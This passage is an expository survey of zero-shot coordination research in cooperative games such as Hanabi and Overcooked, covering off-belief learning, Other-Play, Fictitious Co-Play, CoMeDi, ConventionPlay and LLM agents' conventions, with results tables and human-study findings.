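Off-belief learning differs from an older approach, the cognitive hierarchy, in assuming that past moves were random but future moves will be competent. In a cognitive hierarchy, each level learns the best response to the levels below it. Hu and colleagues compare the two approaches in a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can turn on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal, or end the game and gain 1 point. If the game continues, Bob either guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or takes a safe 0.5 points.

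| Method | What the agents learn | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | A private code that uses the light | 10 if both have the same code, −10 if not |
| Cognitive hierarchy, level 1 | Alice ends the game, because she expects Bob to act at random | 1 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | Alice removes the barrier and Bob names the animal he sees | 5 |

A Bob trained with off-belief learning treats the light as if a random player had turned it on, so he would ignore it and take the 0.5 points. Alice expects this and spends points to remove the barrier, which works with a Bob from any training run. They score 5 points less than they would with a shared code.

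### Why separate runs agree

In self-play, small accidents early in training can determine what a hint means. Off-belief learning prevents this by using π₀ to fix how Bob interprets past hints before π₁ starts training.

Hu and colleagues proved that the procedure has only one possible result for a given base policy and T above zero. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. At the last move, the base policy determines what the player should believe, which fixes the value of each action and so the probability of choosing it. Those probabilities fix the values at the move before, and so on back to the start. Separate runs should therefore learn the same policy, apart from training errors.

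The proof requires players to take turns. If two players act at the same time, each one's best action depends on what the other is about to do. In a one-move game, off-belief learning is the same as self-play. Developers can avoid this problem by putting the moves in order and hiding the first move from the second player, but the result may then depend on the order.

This conversion makes the result unique, but the result can still be poor. In the lever game, the second player would assume that the first had pulled any of the ten levers with equal probability, and so would expect to score 0.1 with a full-scoring lever and 0.09 with the odd one. With a very small T, the second player would choose at random among the nine full-scoring levers, and the first would expect this and do the same. They would average 1/9, compared with 0.9 for Other-Play, and further levels would not change the result.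 Off-belief learning helps when players have to interpret what a partner has already done, which they don't have to do in the lever game.

Nobody can calculate P₀ exactly in a game as large as Hanabi, so Hu and colleagues trained a network to guess a player's hidden hand from the record of a game, assuming the base policy had played it. At each training step, they drew a hand from these guesses, simulated the partner's next move as if that were the real hand, and let the agent learn from the result. The method therefore needs a simulator that can start from any imagined position.

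### What literal play costs

The table shows two-player Hanabi scores for five runs of Other-Play and of each off-belief level, along with the older SAD agents. The last three columns give the agents' scores with partners they had not trained with. The rank-hinting partner is one of the five Other-Play agents. Hu and colleagues made the colour-hinting partner by adding a reward for colour hints early in training. The human clone learned from games on a public website.

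| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With rank-hinting partner | With colour-hinting partner | With human clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
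| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Level 1 scores about 3 points lower than Other-Play in self-play, but its score barely drops when it plays with an agent trained from another seed. It knows both the colour and rank of over 60% of the cards it plays. For about another 28%, it knows only the rank, and Hu and colleagues found that these cards were safe to play whatever their colour.

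Agents at later levels recover the lost points by inferring more from hints. A level 2 Bob assumes that Alice hints as a level 1 agent would, and level 1 agents prefer helpful hints. He can therefore infer that a card she points out is probably useful, and that if she avoids an apparently good action, she may know something he doesn't. These inferences are conventions, and the convention gap shows that agents rely on them more at each level. Separate runs still agree because each level builds on a base they all share.

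Two developers would still have to agree on the base policy and the number of levels, since level 5 loses several points when it plays with level 1. That is much less to agree on than a whole system of hints. Training errors can also grow from one level to the next. In the cat-and-dog game, runs began to differ at higher levels because such errors built up in situations that hardly ever came up in training.

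Other-Play agents from different training runs averaged 21.77 with one another but only 4.05 with the colour-hinting partner. In Hanabi, Other-Play consistently arrives at rank hints for telling a partner to play a card. This shared convention explains part of the agreement between training runs, and it also inflates Other-Play's score of 22.81 with the rank-hinting partner.

When paired with the human clone, the level 4 off-belief agent scored about twice as high as Other-Play. Hu and colleagues inferred that off-belief agents would probably do much better with real people too, but they didn't test this. They also noted that people often adapt to each other within a game, which off-belief learning doesn't capture.

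### What people thought of their partners

People may not want to play again with an agent that scores well. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) paired 29 people with an Other-Play agent and with SmartBot, a hand-written program whose rules include common human conventions. SmartBot had scored 0 with Bard and colleagues' self-play agents. Each person played three games in a row with each agent without knowing which was which, and half the group started with each agent.

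The researchers found no significant difference between the agents' team scores (p = 0.709). But when people compared the two directly, they preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more and found it more reliable and easier to understand. They also thought it was the better player and understood them better. The only question without a clear winner was which agent took more mental effort. Some comments suggested that the Other-Play agent took little effort because people had given up trying to work with it. One person said of its response to hints, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

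The 19 people who rated themselves as more experienced gave the Other-Play agent lower marks for teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Three people reached 24 points in a game with the Other-Play agent, and all three strongly preferred SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with the Other-Play agent and 35 with SmartBot.

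The agents' scores didn't differ significantly, but the agents may still have differed in skill, because Hanabi scores vary a lot and the group was small. Scores also rose from the first three games to the last three, probably because people were learning. Still, the preference for SmartBot was too consistent to result from better scores.

Siu and colleagues point out that Other-Play assumes the partner has also prepared to play with strangers, but human players often agree on conventions before a game and discuss their mistakes afterwards. An agent can avoid arbitrary colour codes and still ignore the conventions that experienced players expect.

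Four years later, the same group tested eight agents, including three trained at different levels of off-belief learning, with 241 people (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*). The researchers first had the agents play with a pool of other programs, many of them trained by unrelated methods.

| Agent | Self-play | With other seeds of the same method | With the whole pool |
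|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.90 | 23.00 | 16.40 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.17 | 23.93 | 13.54 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 21.27 | 21.17 | 12.54 |
| SmartBot | 23.29 | – | 10.39 |

Here Other-Play did better than off-belief learning with unfamiliar partners, whereas off-belief learning did better with the human clone. The average depends on which programs are in the pool, and this pool included several programs closely related to the Other-Play agent. SmartBot did much worse than Other-Play with the other programs, though the two had done about equally well with people in 2021.

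The score a person achieved with an agent only weakly predicted how much the person liked the agent. Self-play and cross-play scores were weak to moderate predictors. The results also suggest that agents should avoid moves that look irrational to people, even if those moves lower the score only slightly.

### Does agreement between seeds survive a change of code?

Zero-shot coordination is supposed to work between agents whose developers have shared only the idea of a training method. Testing this properly would require several teams to implement the method independently. Researchers have nearly always trained one implementation with different seeds instead, so the agents may coordinate because of some detail of the shared code rather than because of the method.

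Hu and colleagues' SAD agents had agreed less when their networks were more complicated, which suggested that details of the training setup matter. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) found that two settings of a common learning algorithm can noticeably change cross-play scores. One of these settings controls how strongly training rewards random behaviour.

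In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested Other-Play in Yokai, a cooperative game recently proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They made 22 versions of the same training program by changing the type of network, the starting weights, the learning-rate schedule and other details known to affect performance. They trained each version with eight seeds, for 176 policies in all, and dropped the 11 versions whose self-play scores were too low.

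| Pairs of agents | Average cross-play score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Different seeds, same version | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| Different versions | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

Changing the code had no measurable effect beyond that of changing the seed. The intervals are consistent with a real gap of perhaps 0.3 points, but not with a collapse like the one between SAD agents in Hanabi.

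A few weak seeds can distort a cross-play average, as one agent did in Hu and colleagues' Hanabi matrix. In one Yokai version, three of the eight seeds produced noticeably weaker policies, and in a full matrix they would appear in almost two thirds of the pairings. Wolski and colleagues used each seed in only one pairing per version when they estimated the margins of error. They also found that scores tended to fall into separate clusters, which a test with few seeds could miss.

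Wolski and colleagues' result makes earlier cross-play scores for Other-Play somewhat more credible as evidence about independently written agents. But it covers only one game and one learning algorithm, and one team wrote all the versions. They dropped some versions, including every one whose network had no memory, so the result applies only to implementations that already play well. They leave open whether it holds for off-belief learning, whose runs should agree in theory but in practice depend on how well a network learns to guess hidden cards.

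They also varied only details that a developer might change without meaning to alter the method. In Hanabi, the colour-hinting partner differed from the other Other-Play agents by a temporary bonus for colour hints. That difference lowered the average score from 21.77 to 4.05.

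## Training with varied partners and varied tasks

Other-Play and off-belief learning keep an agent from forming arbitrary conventions, but its partners may still have some, as people usually do. An agent can prepare for those conventions by training with many partners who play in different ways. In 2021, Strouse and colleagues showed that this can work in Overcooked without any recordings of human play.

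### Fictitious Co-Play

Fictitious Co-Play has two stages. In the first, the researchers used self-play to train 32 agents that differed only in their random seeds. They saved three copies of each agent: one before training, one when it reached half its final score, and one at the end. In the second stage, a new agent trained with all 96 copies, paired with a random one in each game, and learned to maximize its average score. The copies had stopped learning, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

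The seeds are meant to supply different conventions, and the checkpoints different levels of skill. Checkpoints require no extra training, because every run passes through those levels as it learns.

Strouse and colleagues compared the Fictitious Co-Play agent with a self-play agent, an agent from a population of 32 that trained together, and an agent that trained with a model imitating human play, like Carroll and colleagues' human-aware agent. They recruited 114 people online, and each played 20 one-minute games with a shuffled sequence of agents and kitchens. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soups on average (p < 0.001 against each of the others) and did at least as well as the other teams in every kitchen. After every two games, people said which partner they preferred, and they preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to all the others.

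The agent that trained with a clone did worse even though it used human data. But Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen, fewer than Carroll and colleagues did, and used half of that data to build the clone. The result shows that varied artificial partners can be more useful than a clone built from a few games. A better clone might have closed the gap, and they suggest combining clones with varied artificial partners.

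The game recordings give some idea of what people liked. People stood still most of the time, which a self-play agent rarely sees a partner do. In every kitchen except Forced Coordination, the Fictitious Co-Play agent spent more time moving than the other agents did, which suggests that it got stuck behind people less often. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me". In kitchens with two pots, people and the Fictitious Co-Play agent used both about equally, while the other agents used one much more than the other.

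### What finished agents fail to teach

Strouse and colleagues also trained agents with only the 32 finished partners, leaving out the earlier checkpoints. In one version, they varied the partners' network designs to make up for some of the lost variety. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game across the five kitchens.

| Partner in the test | Trained with checkpoints | Trained with finished agents only | Finished agents with varied networks |
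|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Mixed self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Without the checkpoints, the agent still trained with 32 independently trained partners, but it delivered fewer than half as many soups with the human proxy and did significantly worse with people. This is probably because fully trained partners always do their share of the work, so an agent that trains only with them never needs to fetch an onion its partner should have brought or walk around someone who has stopped in front of the pot. With an untrained partner, which contributes almost nothing, the agent delivered only one soup.

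The tests in the second and third rows gave an advantage to training with checkpoints, because that training included untrained agents and the mixed group contained some half-trained agents. The human proxy and the people were fairer tests. Varying the networks helped only when the checkpoints were missing. Agents trained with both varied networks and checkpoints scored 9.9 with the proxy, no better than agents trained with checkpoints alone.

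Checkpoints may not be good substitutes for people of different skill levels. Biswas, Guan and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Pitfalls of Learning to Cooperate with Self Play Agents*, compared self-play agents with people in Overcooked and found that they learn in different patterns. A partly trained agent behaved very differently from a less skilled person.

This criticism applies to the explanation for the method's success, not to the success itself. An untrained network presses buttons at random, while a beginner who has read the instructions knows that soup needs onions and may just be slow. Checkpoints may help because they show the agent many ways a partner can fail to cooperate, whether or not people fail in those ways. If so, the agent has still had little practice with the mistakes human beginners make.

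### When seeds are too much alike

A pool of seeds can also lack variety in its conventions. Suppose 95% of self-play runs end in one convention and 5% in another. A pool of 32 runs then has about a 19% chance of missing the second convention. Even if the pool includes it, an agent trained with the pool will practise it in only a small share of its games.

Hammond and colleagues show that an agent can fail with partners whose conventions were missing from its training. In their game with ten equal levers and two rounds, they trained an agent with five partners, each of which stuck to a different lever. The agent learned to switch to its partner's lever in the second round. It averaged 1.2 in training, because it had a one-in-five chance of matching in the first round and always matched in the second. In tests with partners for all ten levers, it averaged only 0.6, because it had learned to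 copy only the five levers from training and failed with the other five.

As a remedy, they borrow the relabelling from Other-Play. At the start of each training game, they shuffle the labels that the learning agent sees, so that over many games the five partners appear to cover every lever. The agent then averaged 1.1 in tests, which is the highest possible expected score because the first round is a guess.

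In Hanabi, they took 13 existing SAD agents, trained a new agent with some of them, and tested it with the rest.

| Training partners | Average score with the other SAD agents | The same, with shuffled colours in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.15 | 9.12 |
| 6 | 13.09 | 15.40 |
| 11 | 14.69 | 16.34 |

Going from one partner to six helped much more than going from six to eleven. Training with six partners and shuffled colours worked slightly better than training with eleven partners and no shuffling. But the shuffling also taught the agents to give fewer colour hints, since they could not tell how a new partner would interpret them. This made them do worse with off-belief agents, which need to know the colour of about 65% of the cards they play.

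Shuffling labels can only produce relabelled versions of the conventions already in the pool. To find new ones, researchers have to search for them.

### Searching for incompatible partners

A search that rewards each new partner for acting differently from the existing ones can produce differences that don't matter, such as taking another route to the same pot. Sarkar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small game, Blind Bandits, in which two players each choose left or right several times without seeing each other's choices. Many combinations lead to one reward, and players who use any of them work well together. Only one convention leads to the other reward, and it is incompatible with the rest. A method that rewards differences in behaviour can fill its whole pool with partners who pursue the first reward.

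They measure difference by the cross-play score instead. Suppose a set of conventions D already exists, and a share p of future partners will use a new convention, π. Before π joins the set, the best that any member of D can score with those partners is max J(π, π*), taken over every π* in D. Afterwards it is J(π, π). If we judge the set by the best score it offers each future partner, adding π therefore improves the average by at least

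p · [J(π, π) − max J(π, π*)].

A new convention is worth adding if it scores well with itself and badly with everything already in the set. This suggests training each new partner to maximise

J(π, π) − α · J(π, π*),

where π* is now the existing convention that works best with it, and α sets how much incompatibility counts. In Blind Bandits, this reliably produced one convention of each kind.

However, the objective leaves out p, and training can exploit this omission. Suppose the first team in a kitchen scores 10. A policy that divides the work differently also scores 10 with its own copy, but scores 4 with a member of the first team, so with α = 1 its objective is 10 − 4 = 6. Another policy cooks exactly as the first team does, except that it begins by putting a plate in an odd place. Its own copy picks up the plate and the two carry on, scoring 9.5 because of the delay. A member of the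 first team ignores the plate, so the policy stops working and the team scores 0. The objective is then 9.5 − 0 = 9.5, so training favors this policy over the one that divides the work differently.

Sarkar and colleagues call this use of the plate a handshake. The policy has learned to detect an unfamiliar partner and sabotage the game, so it looks like a new convention when it is nearly a copy of an old one. An agent learns very little from practising with such a policy, because no real partner is likely to behave this way.

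The same thing happens in Hanabi, where saboteurs end the game by deliberately playing cards that don't fit. Cui and colleagues developed a method called ADVERSITY that prevents this. Much like off-belief learning, it reinterprets the hidden cards so that any record of play could have come from a game between copies of the same agent. This doesn't work in Overcooked, because both cooks can see everything and there is no hidden information to reinterpret.

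### Making sabotage costly

Sarkar and colleagues' own method, CoMeDi, adds a third kind of training game, called mixed-play. Up to a random moment, each action comes either from a pairing of the new policy with its own copy or from a pairing with an existing partner. The policy doesn't learn from this part. From that moment on, it plays with its own copy, and training rewards it for a high score. The full objective is

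J(π, π) − α · J(π, π*) + β · M(π, π*),

where M is the average score in the second part of the mixed-play games, and β is its weight.

In the earlier plate example, the plate may still be lying on the counter when the second part of a mixed-play game begins, even though the partner is now the policy's own copy. An ignored plate therefore no longer proves that the partner is a stranger, and a policy that sabotages the game by refusing to work risks losing points it could have scored.

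The researchers tested this in a game called Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line of five spaces, and both must move at every step. They score well if they land on the same space, and a player who steps off the line ends the game with a large penalty. The first convention, from ordinary self-play, scored a perfect 2.0 with itself. It also did fairly well with a hand-written player that preferred to go right (1.37), but poorly with one that preferred to go left (0.38). A useful second convention would therefore work well with the player that preferred to go left. The table shows the second convention for different values of β.

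| β | Score with itself | Score with the first convention | Cross-play games in which a player stepped off | Score with the left-leaning player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 1.13 |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 1.23 |

Without mixed-play, two players using the second convention gave up points to signal to each other, and in 16% of cross-play games a player stepped off the line. A small amount of mixed-play stopped this. Too much made the second convention drift back towards the first, and with the mixed-play weight β set to 1, players using the two different conventions got a perfect score together in 24% of games. Users of the method have to tune this weight, which is easier when a game has hand-written test players than when the future partners are unknown.

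For Overcooked, Sarkar and colleagues generated eight conventions and trained one agent to imitate all of them while scoring well with a copy of itself. The objective resembles Lerer and Peysakhovich's, but the examples come from artificial teams. Sarkar and colleagues tested the agent with 25 people in the Coordination Ring layout.

| Partner | Average score with people |
|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 3.68 |
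| An expert human player | 3.25 |
| The same method without mixed-play | 2.48 |
| Agent trained with partners that merely act differently | 2.24 |
| Self-play agent | 2.08 |

CoMeDi's lead was highly significant over the three other agents (p < 0.001) but much less certain over the expert (p = 0.045). Most of its advantage over self-play came from mixed-play. Without mixed-play, the search for incompatible partners added only 0.4 points.

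The researchers then looked at which of the eight conventions people had followed. About half of the situations they examined clearly matched one convention. In half of those, people followed the first convention, which came from ordinary self-play. It was also the most common convention for 20 of the 25 people. That is surprising, given how badly the self-play agent did. It suggests that the agent's usual way of working suited most people well enough, and that it did badly when they departed from it, as they all sometimes did. However, these people were playing with CoMeDi and may have been adjusting to it, which weakens the evidence.

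### Choosing a specialist for each partner

A larger pool of partners helps only if the agent can tell them apart. Ni and colleagues' single Bob instead settled into one compromise for all of its partners, so they train several specialists and choose among them during the game.

They begin with ten self-play teams, each with its own random bonuses for events such as picking up a plate, so that the teams develop different habits. They then measure how similar two teams A and B are by

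s(A, B) = [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)] / [J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂)],

where the subscripts mark the two seats. Two robots that both swerve left have a similarity of 1, and a left-swerver and a right-swerver have a similarity of 0. A standard clustering method sorts the teams into groups with high similarity, and the researchers train one best response for each group. In a kitchen called Large Room, the ten teams fell into three groups.

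To choose a specialist, the agent has to work out which group its partner resembles. The researchers call this "theory of mind", the psychologists' term for reasoning about what others believe and intend. For each group, they train a network to predict what a member will do next, such as "pick up an onion from the pile" or "put an onion in the pot". They also train a general network to make the same predictions for partners from any group. During a game, the agent adds up how far each group's predictions have differed from the general network's and uses the specialist for the closest group. It starts with a random specialist and can switch at every step.

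Ni and colleagues tested the method in seven kitchens with ten new agents. It matched or beat a single best response in six of the kitchens when the cooks could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they could see only part of it. The score dropped when the researchers removed either the grouping or the choice of specialist. When they increased the pool from 5 to 75 teams in Counter Circuit, both methods improved, but the specialists improved more than the single best response.

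Forcing the method to use two to five groups, or giving it a much coarser list of actions to predict, made little difference. However, all the test partners came from the same training method as the pool, and none were people. If a person fits no group, the method can only choose the least bad specialist.

### Partners who can adapt too

The agents described so far are followers that work out what their partner does and adapt to it, even if the partner could have done something better. *ConventionPlay* gives the example of a cook who joins a kitchen and could either accept the existing division of tasks or propose an improvement that the others can manage.

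Whether a player should propose a convention depends on what the partner can do. Suppose two players try to match 20 times, scoring 1 point for a match on A and 0.5 for a match on B, and the partner starts with B. A player who switches to B at once scores about 10 points. A player who insists on A for the first three tries scores nothing on those tries, then 17 points if the partner switches to A. If the partner can only do B, the player gives up after the third try and scores 8.5. Insisting has the higher expected score if the chance that the partner can adapt is above about 18%.

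An agent can learn this only if some of its training partners can adapt and others cannot. *ConventionPlay* trains a pool of agents by self-play and uses the cross-play matrix to sort them into conventions. It then trains intermediate agents, each with partners from some but not all of the conventions, so that each can follow a different subset. The final agent trains with both the rigid self-play agents and these partly flexible ones.

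The researchers tested it on three tasks: a matching game with 20 tries, a task in which two players have to meet at one of six landmarks, and one in which they use tools in a suitable order to build an object. The table gives normalised scores for the versions in which every convention has a different payoff. "Best other" is the highest score among seven agents trained by other methods, including Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi.

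| Task | Rigid partners: ConventionPlay | Rigid partners: best other | Flexible partners: ConventionPlay | Flexible partners: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 36.6 | 37.4 | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Meeting | 60.6 | 56.5 | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| Building | 44.7 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 14.5 |

*ConventionPlay* reports that its agent gains 10–50% with flexible partners and loses no more than 5% with rigid ones. The loss was somewhat larger in one version of the building task, where some of the conventions had equal payoffs: the agent scored 74.3 with rigid partners, while the best other agent scored 81.3. The agent loses points because it keeps trying to get its partner to switch conventions. With a rigid partner who used the worst convention in the matching game, most of the other agents adopted that convention within three tries, while this one took three to six.

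Some followers did worse with flexible partners than with rigid ones. When all the options in the matching game gave the same reward, the Fictitious Co-Play agent averaged 95 with rigid partners but only 66 with flexible ones. In the building task, two followers often got stuck, each waiting for the other to commit. An agent trained only with partners that have fixed habits does not need to learn to go first.

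The flexible test partners were made the same way as the flexible training partners, which favours ConventionPlay. The researchers also wrote some flexible partners by hand and found the same pattern. They didn't test the agent with people, who might respond differently to a partner that ignores their choice several times in a row. Their tasks also had only a few conventions.

### One partner and many kitchens

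All these methods vary the partner. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, kept ordinary self-play with a single partner and varied the task instead. Their agent looks for the policy π that maximises

the average of J(π, π) over many different kitchens.

The first test of this approach used a small grid. Two players start on opposite sides and earn points while they stand on two different green squares. In the fixed version, the squares are equally far from both players, so one must go up and the other down. Self-play fails here as it does in the robots' game. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play learned to go to whichever square its partner didn't, but it failed once the squares moved.

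Jha and colleagues trained their own agent with the players and squares in new positions in each game, and excluded the fixed version from training. When they paired separately trained agents in the fixed version, the agents averaged 0.931. A player who responded perfectly to either arrangement would score 0.955.

For Overcooked, the researchers wrote a program that can generate up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the five original kitchens, places the onions, plates, pots and serving areas at random, and sometimes rotates the layout by 90 degrees. It ensures that a team can deliver soup in every kitchen. The researchers kept the five original kitchens out of training, though the agents trained in kitchens with the same walls.

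Every method trained agents for three billion steps. In the five original kitchens, agents trained in varied kitchens worked better with agents from other seeds than did those trained in the original kitchens by self-play or Fictitious Co-Play. Extra training in a single kitchen raised their scores there but lowered them in unfamiliar ones. In 100 new kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play agents scored zero, as did agents trained by E3T, a method in which a policy plays with a partly randomised version of itself and learns to predict its partner's actions.

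The researchers then had 80 people play with the agents, half in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. The agent trained in varied kitchens had never trained in either, yet it scored higher with people than Fictitious Co-Play did (p < 0.001). E3T, which had trained in the same kitchen where it played with people, scored highest. But people rated the agent trained in varied kitchens better than E3T on all seven questions, including how well it adapted to them and how frustrating it was. That agent also bumped into people least often.

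Jha and colleagues suggest that the agent may score lower than E3T because it adapts to people even when they play badly. This fits the ratings, but E3T also had a simpler advantage, since it had been trained in that kitchen.

Combining varied partners with varied tasks worked poorly in one experiment. When the researchers trained E3T agents in varied kitchens, the agents' average score in the original kitchens with partners trained from other seeds fell from 130.5 to 28.2. The researchers think the random behaviour in E3T made learning harder and that a larger network with more training might fix this, so the result is weak evidence about whether the combination can work.

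### Is self-play the cause, or the fixed task?

Jha and colleagues say their results challenge the view that self-play is not enough for coordination with new partners. They have a good case in Overcooked, because their agent never met another policy in training, so the improvement can't have come from other partners. An agent trained in a single kitchen can score well by memorising a route, such as walking to the third square from the left. When the pots move every game, it has to respond to where things are, including its partner. Tesauro similarly credited the dice in backgammon with forcing his program out of familiar positions.

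Memory seems to be necessary too. On the small grid, agents without it never achieved a positive score, however varied the positions.

The case is not entirely settled even for Overcooked. In 2024, Ruhdorfer and colleagues also trained agents across generated kitchens and found that the agents did poorly with new partners in unfamiliar kitchens. Jha and colleagues point out that some of the generated kitchens were impossible for any team to solve.

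Varying the task removes a convention only if the convention fails on some of the tasks. "Walk to the third square from the left" fails as soon as the pot moves, but "always swerve left" works on every road. Jha and colleagues recognise that all their agents might have learned the same convention, such as walking clockwise. The agents would then do well together without being able to work with anyone else. The games with people are the best evidence that this didn't happen.

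A harder version of their grid game may show the limit. It has two green squares and two pink ones, and the players score by standing on both squares of the same colour. Moving the squares around gives the agents no reason to prefer green to pink, so one run could learn "always green" and another "always pink". In the fixed version of this game, the average score between agents from separate runs was 0.404, down from 0.931 with green squares alone but still higher than the 0.251 for Fictitious Co-Play. The researchers did not establish why the score fell, and the game is also harder in other ways.

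Hanabi is the clearest reason to doubt that varying the task is enough. Every game begins with a newly shuffled deck, so self-play agents train on many different deals. The SAD agents still developed private codes, because a code that uses blue to mean "discard your first card" works equally well with any deal. Jha and colleagues suggest that their method might help in Hanabi, based on results from a version of the grid game in which players see only the squares around them. Their agents averaged 0.74 with new partners in that version, compared with 0.61 for Fictitious Co-Play and 0.03 for self-play, but the game doesn't require players to interpret hints.

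## Conventions among language-model agents

A self-play agent starts with random weights, so its only conventions are the ones it develops with its training partner. A language model has already been trained on a vast amount of human text before it plays its first game, including the alphabet in order and many lists that start at 1. Two models from different companies might therefore choose the same signal without having played together, even where many codes would work equally well.

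A language model can choose a convention for a game as it plays, working from rules in its prompt and with no change to its weights. Training with copies of itself can also fix a convention in its weights, as happened with the Hanabi agents. Only this training can produce the self-play failure in the strict sense, but recent experiments have mostly studied models that choose a convention as they play.

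### Nine games without any training

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave language models written descriptions of small cooperative games. The text agents chose one action at a time, while the code agents wrote a program in advance that could play both roles. In the prompts, the researchers told the agents that their partner would come from an independent source and asked for the highest possible cross-play score.

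The researchers tested these nine games:

- Cat and Dog is the game that Hu and colleagues used for off-belief learning. Alice can signal the animal with a light for free, or pay to remove the wall, which leaves the team with a safe 5 points.
- Ad-Hoc Conventions is ten rounds of much the same game, so the players can establish a code as they go. A harder version randomly connects Alice's buttons to the signals Bob sees.
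- In Tiny Hanabi, each player holds one of two cards, and the first player's action can reveal that player's card to the second. Perfect signalling earns 10 points and a safe action earns 8. The original game has one best code, and a modified version has two equally good ones.
- In Brittle Bridge and Narrow Tunnel, one player has to go first while the other waits.
- In the Matrix Game, the players choose a row and a column from a table with several equally good cells.
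- In Permuted Levers, the players have ten rounds to match on one of five equal levers, which each player sees numbered differently.

Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 each wrote six programs per game. The table shows their average scores. In self-play, one program plays both roles. The last column gives the score a pair can get without sharing a code.

| Game | Self-play | Cross-play, same model | Cross-play, different models | Safe score |
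|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 | 5 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 96.33 | 76.19 | 25.49 | 50 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, harder version | 73.40 | 54.76 | 51.21 | 50 |
| Tiny Hanabi, one best code | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 | 8 |
| Tiny Hanabi, two best codes | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 | 8 |
| Brittle Bridge | −184.61 | −86.34 | −146.85 | – |
| Narrow Tunnel | −11.47 | −24.20 | −21.83 | – |
| Matrix Game | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 | – |
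| Permuted Levers | 4.58 | 6.10 | 5.49 | – |

In three of the games, programs written by different models scored less together than they would have by playing safe. The same-model averages are rough because each model's six programs form only three separate pairs.

In Brittle Bridge and Permuted Levers, the programs did worst in self-play. That can't happen with a fully converged self-play policy, but these programs had no training to remove their mistakes. One of Claude's lever programs starts on the lever it sees as number 1, switches to its partner's lever if that has a higher number, and otherwise stays. If two copies start on different levers, each sees the other on a higher number, so they swap. Each then sees the other on a lower number, so they stay on different levers for the rest of the game. Claude's programs averaged 2.27 in self-play but 6.20 with other models' programs.

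### Where shared text helps and where it doesn't

The version of Tiny Hanabi with two equally good codes is the best evidence that shared text can replace joint training. Programs written by different models averaged 9.53, well above the safe score of 8. The models' written reasoning shows that they did this by independently matching the letters to the numbers in order, with A for card 1 and C for card 2. According to Hayler and colleagues, traditional zero-shot methods get only the safe score because they can't use the names of the actions.

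In the original version, the best code is the reverse, with A for card 2 and C for card 1, so alphabetical order conflicts with the payoffs. One GPT-5.2 program used the best code, while one of Claude's programs used A for card 1 and B for card 2, which it labeled natural. The average for different models fell to 6.48, even though the game has only one best solution.

Hayler and colleagues built another game around this conflict. One lever pays 1.01, slightly more than the rest, and a big red arrow points to a different lever. The arrow is a focal point in Schelling's sense, while the higher payoff stands out from the rules alone, like the odd lever in Hu and colleagues' game. Players can coordinate on either lever if they both choose the same one. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff.

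Models that all use a natural order can also differ on what that order is. In Cat and Dog, many programs put cat before dog and on before off, so a lit bulb meant cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so an unlit bulb meant cat. Translating the game into German could reverse the order of the animals, because *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

Conventions from human text can cause a failure if only one player applies them. The researchers had text agents play a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and a single life. To get GPT-5.2 to play a red 1, Gemini 3 Pro hinted all the 1s in GPT's hand. These included a yellow 1, which was useless because the team had already played one. Many human players follow the "Good Touch Principle" of hinting only cards the team will eventually play. GPT treated the hint as following this principle, played the yellow 1 first and lost the game.

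Text agents generally did well at Hint-Guess, a game that rewards more ordinary inferences. One player shows a card from their own hand to indicate which card in the partner's hand is the target. The agents roughly matched the human average of 0.75 and nearly always chose the hint a person would. The exceptions came from overcomplicated reasoning. In one game, the hinter showed a card identical to the target, but GPT-5.4 had worked out an elaborate code in which that card stood for a different one. Code agents did poorly because they relied on such codes much more often.

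### Two ways across a bridge

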